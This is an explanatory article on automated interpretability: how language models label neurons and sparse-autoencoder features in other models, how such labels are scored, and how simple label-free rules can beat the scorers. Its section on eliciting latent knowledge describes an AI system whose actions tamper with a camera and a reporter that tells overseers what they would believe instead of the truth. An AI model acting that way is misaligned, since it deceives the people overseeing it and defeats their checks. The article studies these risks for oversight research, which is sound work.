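# Automated interpretability as an early trial of AI-assisted concept mapping

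## What concept translation means and why neuron labels are an early trial of it

Automated interpretability is the practice of using one language model to describe what goes on inside another. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It contains many weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and it computes a new set of values for each text it processes. Nobody designs those values to have particular meanings, and for a long time the only way to find out what one of them tracked was for a person to examine it. In May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its GPT-4 model to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Researchers have since applied the method to other components, and newer systems describe a whole internal state in free text.

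Neuron labels are often just a few words long. They interest people who work on AI safety partly because they look like a small, early version of a more ambitious project, in which AI assistants would explain to humans how models far more capable than today's represent the world.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a word. At each token, every layer of the network computes lists of numbers, and both the lists and the individual numbers are called activations. Most current models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network further processes the information at each token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, places neurons in the feed-forward network. That network multiplies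 the incoming list by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the new list by a second matrix. Each number in the list between the two matrices belongs to one neuron, which fires when its number is positive. This list is typically four times as long as the incoming one.

A natural way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it and look for what they have in common. Sometimes the answer is clear, as with the neurons in vision models that researchers have found to detect curves. In language models, clear answers seem to be rare. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no sensible phrase covers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

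The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can work. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The drawback is interference, since one concept's presence makes others look faintly present too. Interference stays low if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. The group trained tiny networks to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, a network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed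 pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon. Polysemantic neurons follow almost directly, because when there are more concepts than neurons, the concepts cannot each have a neuron to themselves. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalize from toy networks to real ones.

If the meaning lies along directions, somebody has to find the directions, and the standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a great many activations from one place in the subject model, the model whose insides they want to describe. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. Call an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a list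 of $D$ numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

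Each $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$ is itself a list of $D$ numbers, in other words a direction in the space of activations. That direction is what "feature" means here, and the $F$ directions together make up the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \, \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}\|_2$$

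The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum after $\lambda$ penalizes feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. This sum includes the length of each direction because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. As a result, each activation is approximated by a combination of a small fraction of the SAE's features.

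A small example shows why this works and when it fails. Suppose a network stores three colours in two dimensions, as three arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, and the SAE's encoder and decoder both use exactly those arrows, with no biases. If only red is present, at strength 2, the encoder computes 2 for red and −1 each for green and blue. ReLU removes the two negatives, and the decoder returns the original activation exactly. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the encoder gives 0.5 for each and nothing for blue, so it finds the right colours at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and there is nothing left to decode. Sparsity keeps a network out of this last case, because few colours are present at once.

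Later SAEs differ mainly in how they force most strengths to zero. Some keep only the K largest, and others drop everything below a learned threshold. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes both kinds. It calls the learned directions "latents" to avoid confusion with the concepts the model is supposed to be using. That caution is fair, because a feature here is something an SAE found, and showing that it matches a concept the subject model relies on takes separate evidence.

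*Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a small transformer, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others respond to sarcasm or to errors in code.

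The decomposition also leaves a good deal out, and even good labels for SAE features cannot cover what the SAE failed to capture. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that when GPT-4 ran on reconstructed activations instead of the real ones, it performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

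### Ontology identification

An SAE produces directions without names. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is easy to name because people already have the concept and the model turns out to have something very close to it. Other features may be harder to name, because a model's ontology, which in this literature means the things and categories it uses to represent the world, may differ from ours.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard statement of the problem. It describes a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. At its core is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose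 forecast footage looks good to people. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. Unless its forecast is a lucky guess, a predictor that gets such footage right must somehow represent the tampering, which people watching the screen can't see.

One might train an additional component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The training data would be simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do perfectly on this data. A direct translator reports the diamond's location as represented in the predictor's state, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly,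 which includes all the training data, and differ exactly when a person is fooled. It is not obvious which one training would produce.

If people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at every point in space, then direct translation is a short search through the points to find the diamond and see which human category its location falls under. Ontology identification is the task of finding such a correspondence between the parts of a model's internal picture of the world and given human concepts. Strictly, ARC reserved the term for a simplified setting in which the model reasons by inference in a probabilistic model, and the whole difficulty is to match that model to the human one. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, described the work's core difficulty as learning how to map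 between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The vault example is an easy case because the human and the model both have the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues also considered a model that represents only atoms where people see solid objects, and a model that forecasts society from abstractions about the spread of ideas without representing any individual's beliefs. They worried most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and might not even seem like categories to a human. Their example was large language models, which they thought might mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to locate, but might also do some computation that is alien and has no short explanation. They were also unsure how much of the whole problem ontology identification accounts for, and said it might be 50% of the remaining difficulty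 or 5%.

### Leaving the mapping to AI assistants

People cannot go through a model's features by hand when there are millions of them and they may not be familiar. One response is to let AI systems do the work. The third pillar of OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) was to train AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI argued that evaluating such research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could move to reviewing what the systems produce. It also acknowledged that AI assistance might amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and that the least capable model that could really help might already be dangerous if it were not aligned.

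The neuron labels of May 2023 came out of this plan. OpenAI tied them to the same pillar, writing "we want to automate the alignment research work itself", and saw it as an advantage that the explanations would improve as models became more intelligent and more helpful as assistants. Two months later, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured to a new team with a four-year deadline. The team's goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI did not describe any of this in ARC's terms, but if assistants are to take over alignment research, their work would include finding which internal quantity stands for the diamond.

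ARC had already considered a related idea, in which AI assistants do science on people's behalf and teach them the results until human understanding catches up with the predictor's. Even assuming the assistants were honest, Christiano and colleagues found that this could fail, because training a network to predict may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything that resembles science. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, with a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does, and thought the explainer might well take far more compute to train. People would then have a strong predictor, but no assistant that was practical to train and could bring their understanding up to the predictor's level.

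They saw a way around this through interpretability. People don't need to rediscover what the predictor has learned, because they have the predictor and can examine it. Finding the right mapping might take much less work than building the model did, and its correctness might be obvious once somebody proposed it. They called this a hope, and they wanted an account of how anyone would recognize a correct mapping. OpenAI's claim that evaluation is easier than production rests on much the same hope. Both depend on people being able to check a proposed translation.

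Labelling tests a small part of this. An AI system receives data from inside another model and describes what it found in human words, without a person reading the data. It does this for hundreds of thousands of units (neurons or features) at a time. The labels can also be checked, because each one implies something about when its unit fires, and the unit's actual activations are recorded.

Neuron labelling is only a partial trial of concept translation. One reason is that each label describes a single unit, while an answer about the diamond might depend on many units and on what later layers do with them. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences, and a label that records only when the neuron fires is equally true in both cases. OpenAI hoped eventually to explain whole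 circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together.

People already had words for DNA sequences, legal language and a famous bridge, so a good label for one of these shows that an AI can recognize a human concept inside a model. ARC was worried about concepts that have no such word. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent a concept that humans don't understand and can't name. Elhage and colleagues had declined to define features as human-understandable properties for a similar reason, since AlphaFold might depend on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet understood. A labelling run does reach such units, because it covers everything in a layer, but it is hard to learn much from them. If no label fits a unit, the unit may represent something alien or a jumble of familiar concepts, or the explainer, the model that writes the labels, may have missed a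 pattern.

The explaining model has mostly been more capable than the model it explains. GPT-4 explained GPT-2. Among the later pairings that Feldhus and Kopf list, GPT-4 described features from Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did the same for one with 8 billion. Anthropic had the larger Claude 3 Opus rate how well descriptions fitted Claude 3 Sonnet's features. The proposal to defer concept mapping, however, requires assistants to explain models at least as capable as themselves. OpenAI expects better assistants to produce better explanations, but the models that need explaining will be improving over the same years.

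## How a language model writes and scores a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure behind OpenAI's neuron labels, and most later pipelines are variations on it. Researchers record the subject model's activations on a large body of text. An explainer model reads passages in which a unit was active, along with the activations, and writes a label. A scorer model then receives the label and some text, but no activations, and predicts where the unit fired. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activations, the higher the label's score. In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 both wrote and scored the labels, and the subject model was GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

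Without the scoring step, a label would only be a plausible guess. But the score also depends on the scorer. A weak scorer can fail to use a good label, and, as Feldhus and Kopf point out, a high score might partly reflect the scorer's own skill at matching patterns.

### Collecting activations

Researchers run the subject model over a sample of text and record which tokens activate each unit and how strongly. The 2023 sample had 50,000 texts, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure to SAE features, using ten million tokens from a public collection of training text, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. Others have since built on its released code.

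The choice of text limits which units can be labeled. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B that Paulo and colleagues studied had about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired in the sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When the group switched to text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A feature for DNA sequences would not fire in a sample that contained no DNA, so the explainer would have no examples to work from.

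Small technical choices can also affect a label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the activations of GPT-2 features on passages from Neuronpedia, a public library of features and their labels. The new values had a median correlation of 0.98 with the library's when the passages included the marker token that normally opens a text, but only 0.08 without it. GPT-2 produces an unusually large activation at the first position of any text, and without the marker that position holds the first real word. An explainer using the mismatched data would describe an artefact of the missing marker.

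### Choosing what the explainer sees

A unit may have thousands of recorded examples, but the explainer can read only a few dozen. Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated a neuron most strongly, because this worked better than showing it random ones. Strong activations usually make the pattern easiest to see, but the unit may also fire weakly on many other texts, and a label based on the top examples might not cover them.

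Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the top examples with labels written from examples spread over the whole activation range. One of their features responds to the word "buffer". Given only the top examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given the wider sample, it also included zones, cushions, the word "buff" and the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the narrower one scored 0.80 and 0.74. On both tests, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1.

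Wide sampling can also make the pattern harder to find. For another feature, the explainer used the top examples to write a label about food, leftovers and the pleasure of eating, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Given the wider sample, it wrote a label about tokens that come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than guessing.

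Over a set of about 500 features, labels from the wider samples scored higher on average. They did better on weak activations, while labels from the top examples were better at ruling out texts on which the feature did not activate. The higher average is partly a result of the test design. The group drew the test examples evenly from all ten deciles of the activation range, which favours labels based on the same spread, and they note that a test on top examples only would not have shown the difference. EleutherAI, the open research group behind the pipeline, had observed in an earlier post that weak activations tend to have less to do with what the feature seems to capture, so it is not obvious that a label ought to account for them. The strongest examples may be the best guide to which concept a feature stands for, but a label has to cover the weak ones too if it is meant to predict everything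 the feature does.

Paulo and colleagues chose to show the explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens each. Showing more examples raised scores slightly, but the gain levelled off. The length of the examples is a more serious restriction, because if a feature responds to something several paragraphs back, a 32-token example will leave it out. With longer passages, researchers would have to show fewer of them or pay for a stronger explainer. The group left features that depend on distant text for later work.

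### Asking for a label

In the 2023 version, the explainer received a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Paulo and colleagues instead present each example as running text, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and their activation strengths listed underneath. They ask the explainer for a short description of what the examples have in common, and tell it that it need not mention uninformative examples and should not list several possible interpretations. An explainer that follows these instructions has to give a polysemantic unit either a vague label or one that covers only part of what the unit does.

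A few worked examples come before the real data. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer provided is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

Changing the prompt made little difference. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.75. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not significantly improve the labels and took much longer. In earlier experiments, EleutherAI had found that extra reasoning and information could lead the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

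### Simulation

The scoring method of Bills and colleagues is simulation. The scorer reads the label and a text and predicts, for every token, how active the unit was. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

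Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation at token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ is the predicted one, and the bars denote averages over all tokens of all test texts. The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth give about 0. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect it, so if the scorer predicts 5 wherever the true value is 10, and 0 wherever it is 0, the correlation is still 1.

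Suppose a unit fires only on the token "2000", and the explainer has labelled it "the numbers 2000 and 2001". The test text is "In the 2000 and 2001 seasons", with each word as one token. The true activations are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). A scorer that follows the label predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0). The averages are 1.67 and 3.33. Multiplying the deviations from these averages token by token and adding up gives 66.7 for the top of the fraction. The two sums of squares under the roots are 83.3 and 133.3, so

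$$r = \frac{66.7}{\sqrt{83.3}\,\sqrt{133.3}} \approx 0.63$$

If "2001" is removed from the text, the true activations and the predictions are both (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the score is 1. The label is as wrong as before, but the text no longer contains a token that would show the error. If "2001" stays and hundreds of ordinary tokens are added, all with true and predicted activations of 0, the score rises only to about 0.71.

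The formula treats the two lists alike, so a label that was too narrow by the same amount would also get 0.63. If the unit fired equally on "2000" and "2001" and the label mentioned only "2000", the lists would swap places. Which mistakes show up depends on the test texts. Passages in which the unit fires will reveal many omissions but few false alarms, because a false alarm requires text that fits the label but doesn't make the unit fire. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that covers every "stop" is too broad, but a scorer that relies on it can still get a high correlation.

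Most units don't fire on most text, so a test that used only random passages might never activate the unit, and the formula would then divide by zero. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported top-and-random scores, for which they mixed the passages that activated a neuron most strongly with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including the top passages. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers all its behaviour, and a test weighted towards its strongest activations shows how well the method might work if researchers solved that problem.

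The scorer can predict activations by writing a number for each token in turn, but this is slow. Bills and colleagues also used a faster method. They gave the scorer a text with every activation marked as unknown and read off the probabilities it assigned to the numbers 0 to 10 at each unknown position. The predicted activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. This is faster because the scorer processes the text only once and generates almost nothing. But it requires access to the scorer's probabilities for tokens in its own prompt, and Paulo and colleagues note that companies offering the strongest closed models do not provide it.

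Bills and colleagues had a stricter test in mind, which they called ablation scoring. They ran the subject model with the neuron's true activations replaced by the scorer's predictions, and measured how far the model's output moved. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

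where $m(x)$ is the subject model's normal output for text $x$, $s(x)$ the predicted activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are, and here it is averaged over tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions can stand in for the real activations without changing the output, and 0 if they are no better than the neuron's average. Bills and colleagues found it expensive and mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable proxy.

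### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the effort spent simulating SAE features is wasted. Most of these features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, and nearly all the variation in such a feature's activation comes from whether it fires at all. Predicting its average strength when it fires, and zero otherwise, would therefore capture most of the variation. On this view, a label should work as a classifier that separates text where the feature fires from text where it does not.

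Detection tests a label on whole passages. In this pipeline, the scorer reads the label and five passages at a time, then answers 1 for each passage where it expects the feature to be active somewhere and 0 for the rest. Fuzzing tests the label on tokens. Some words in each passage are marked with double angle brackets, and the scorer answers whether they are the words the label describes. The fuzzing prompt includes a worked example for a label about positions in American football. In one passage, the brackets enclose "tight end" before a player's name, and the correct answer is 1. In another, they enclose "about" and "men" in a sentence on coaches, and the correct answer is 0.

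Both tests use balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{positives}} + \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{negatives}}\right)$$

In detection, the positives are passages on which the feature fires, and in fuzzing they are passages with the right words marked. The hit rate is the fraction of positives the scorer accepts, and the correct-rejection rate is the fraction of negatives it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, which matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI's version of detection used 50 activating passages, five from each decile of the activation range, and 20 random ones. A scorer that always answered 1, accepting every passage, would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

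The wrong label from the earlier example would score very well here. On 50 passages that contain "2000", a scorer using the label "the numbers 2000 and 2001" would correctly answer 1 every time. If none of the 20 random passages contains "2001", it rejects them all and the balanced accuracy is 1. Even if two of them do, the correct-rejection rate is 18/20 and the score is 0.95. Detection also misses the mistake in "In the 2000 and 2001 seasons", because the feature fires in that passage and the scorer's answer for the whole passage is right. Fuzzing could catch it only if the wrong marks landed on "2001", which would be rare because EleutherAI placed them on randomly chosen silent tokens within activating passages.

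One remedy is to look for hard negatives, passages that don't activate the unit although an imprecise label would suggest they do. EleutherAI tried taking them from neighbouring features, whose directions in the SAE's dictionary are close to that of the feature being tested. If the SAE had a separate feature for "2001", the passages that activate it would be good tests of the label on the "2000" feature. EleutherAI considered this method unfinished because neighbouring features are sometimes active on the same text, so a passage chosen as a negative may be a positive.

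Detection and fuzzing test a label in different ways, and simulation is harder than either. Paulo and colleagues studied one feature whose label read, in part, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, but 0.19 on simulation, where it had to work out which part of each link activated the feature. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognized the right kind of verb when it was marked, but such verbs are so common that the label did not help it pick out the passages that activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

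### Why the cheaper tests took over

The main reason is cost. The following table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring labels on 100 passages per feature, at 2024 prices. The last two columns give the cost in dollars per 100,000 features, first with an open model as scorer and then with a closed one.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
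|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 | 5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 | 6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 | 219,100 |

At these prices, with Llama as the scorer, detection for the 34 million features of Anthropic's largest SAE would cost about $200,000 and token-by-token simulation about $6.4 million. Writing the labels is a small part of the total cost, at $200 per million features according to Paulo and colleagues.

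The cost gap is wider than a comparison within one column suggests. Fuzzing and detection scores were about the same with Llama as with Claude, so the cheaper scorer is good enough for them. Simulation scores were higher on average with Claude. The group therefore thought the fair comparison was between fuzzing with Llama, at $676, and simulation with Claude, at $31,500 or more.

Detection and fuzzing are also cheaper to run than simulation, so researchers can test each label on more text. Simulation studies usually relied on a few passages per unit, mostly ones that activated it strongly. Detection and fuzzing make it practical to use a hundred passages from across the activation range and a hundred on which the feature is inactive.

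Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but they may not measure the same thing. On 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people judge how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that simulation was the better test.

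The group tried even cheaper tests, one of which uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into lists of numbers. The test checks whether the label's list is closer to the lists for passages that activate the feature than to the lists for passages that don't. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings, and the group suggests it mainly for quick sorting.

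### Current practice

Pipelines in 2026 still follow these steps, but their settings vary considerably between studies. *DECODE* (2026) takes 20 examples per feature from Neuronpedia, five from each quarter of the activation range, and scores three separately written labels for each feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) draw ten passages from a feature's top 100 and use Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so that a difference between two explainers cannot come from the scorer. They found that such settings affected scores more than the design of the SAE did, and they ask researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of random draws, the exact explainer and at least one measure of how stable the scores are.

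Some studies leave out the prediction step. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and return a description and a score in one answer. The paper checks GPT-4o's annotations against people's, but the score reflects only how clear the pattern looks in passages GPT-4o has already seen. The study doesn't test whether the description would predict the feature's behaviour on new passages.

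Delisle and Tan (2026) used a more careful setup in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* to test whether a change in how they trained SAEs produced features that are easier to describe. For each SAE, they labelled the 100 features whose removal most damaged the subject model's predictions, and 100 random ones. The explainer was given up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five more from each quarter of its activation range. The scorer judged 50 passages on which the feature was active, 50 random passages on which it was inactive, and up to 50 harder inactive ones.

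The explainer's examples and the scorer's passages came from different Wikipedia articles. By contrast, Chen found that the current version of the code from Paulo and colleagues selects both sets with the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test examples for every feature.

Delisle and Tan report the AUROC instead of balanced accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen active passage above a randomly chosen silent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1, as with balanced accuracy. The AUROC uses the scorer's confidence, so nobody has to set a confidence threshold in advance for a yes.

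They also used two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and ran everything twice, swapping the models' roles the second time. For the 100 most important features in a standard SAE on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the mean score against random silent passages was 0.55 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.67 with the roles reversed. The score for the same features therefore depended noticeably on which model wrote the labels and which scored them.

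## What scores the labels earned and when a score misleads

The vast majority of OpenAI's 2023 labels scored poorly. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, over 1,000 had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300. When Chen sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data, the average score was 0.160. A correlation of that size means the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

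SAE features have since received higher scores, mostly on detection and fuzzing, which are easier tests. Chen collected fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small features. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on four text collections, so their averages appear below as ranges. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE tests that includes a version of detection, and ran it on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features.

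| Subject model and layer | Test | Scorer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Fuzzing (balanced accuracy) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Fuzzing (balanced accuracy) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Detection (SAEBench version) | SAEBench's default model | 0.839 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Detection (AUROC) | Gemini Flash | 0.655 to 0.688 |
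| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Simulation (correlation) | Gemini Flash | 0.567 to 0.705 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.84 means that the scorer misclassifies about one passage in six, if active and silent passages count equally. Only the last row is on the same scale as the 2023 result of 0.160. Its values are several times higher, but the subject model, the scorer and the choice of passages all differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how much easier features are to label than neurons.

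### What a rule can score without the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if a wrong label would have scored lower. Chen's preprint tests this on the 1,001 fuzzing runs Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. All but one used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. In each run, the scorer judged the marked tokens in 20 passages where the feature fires and five where it does not.

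Neuronpedia cuts its active passages to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The code marks the tokens that reach at least 30% of the peak, and these almost always include the ninth. On silent passages it marks randomly chosen tokens, but it resets the random seed before each draw, so the same positions come up every time and the ninth is almost never one of them. Chen's rule answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. It uses neither the label nor the text, yet it reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model scorers, which had the labels, averaged 0.838. Another rule just counts the marks, which average 3.6 on silent passages and 1.9 on active ones, and it scores 0.969.

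The first figure is somewhat uncertain. Neuronpedia does not record which tokens the scorers saw marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the inferred seed is wrong, the marks on the silent passages were on different tokens. With those marks placed at random, the ninth-token rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. A drop of about this size is expected, because 3.6 marks scattered over 17 tokens include the ninth token roughly a fifth of the time, and the rule then accepts a passage it should reject. The counting rule does not use positions, so it is unaffected.

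It is also unclear whether the language models used either cue. For the first 50 features in the SAE, Chen looked at the passages where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. In 11 of them, the feature fired but the ninth token was unmarked, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten. In the other five, the feature didn't fire but the ninth token was marked, and every scorer correctly rejected all five. So the scorers showed little sign of following the position of the marks, though 16 passages are too few to settle it.

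It is harder to rule out that scorers relied on the number of marked tokens. They tended to do better on the features where the counting rule did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. But scorers using the labels properly could also produce this correlation. In their fuzzing prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer that a passage is correct only if every marked token fits the label, so a passage with more wrong marks is easier to reject.

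The 0.838 may therefore reflect the labels fairly, but the score alone doesn't establish this, because a one-line rule that doesn't use the labels does better on the same passages. Other pipelines have similar problems. Newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma 2 2B use passages of 127 tokens with the peak anywhere, and the rule about the centre token falls to 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981 there, against 0.794 for the language models, although Chen found only 27 such runs. The current code from Paulo and colleagues always marks one particular position in silent passages and rarely marks it in active ones, so answering yes when that position is unmarked scores 0.978. SAEBench's score of 0.839 comes from passages shown without marks, so neither kind of rule applies to it.

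Simulation has a different weakness. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first, followed by the others. A rule that predicts uniform activity on those five texts and none on the rest has a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations. It beats GPT-4's simulation on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw the order of the files, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data, so this is no evidence that GPT-4 cheated. What it does show is how much credit a correlation over pooled texts gives for telling active texts from inactive ones. Chen splits the score into two parts:

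$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,\rho_{\text{texts}} + \rho_{\text{tokens}}\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{tokens}}$ is the correlation between predicted and true activations after subtracting each text's average, so it measures skill at finding the right tokens within a text, and $\rho_{\text{texts}}$ is the correlation between the texts' predicted and true averages. The share of the variation in the true activations that lies between texts is $\eta^2$, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in a text the same value has $\hat\eta = 1$, so the second term disappears and the score can be at most $\eta$. For the 400 neurons $\eta$ averaged 0.288, so someone who knew only each text's average activation would score almost twice as high as GPT-4 did.

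Chen proposes printing two numbers beside every score. The first is the best score that any rule gets on the same passages without using the label. The second is the score the same scorer gets when the labels are shuffled, so that each feature is judged by another feature's label. A score counts as evidence about the label only if it is higher than the first number and the second number is no higher than the first.

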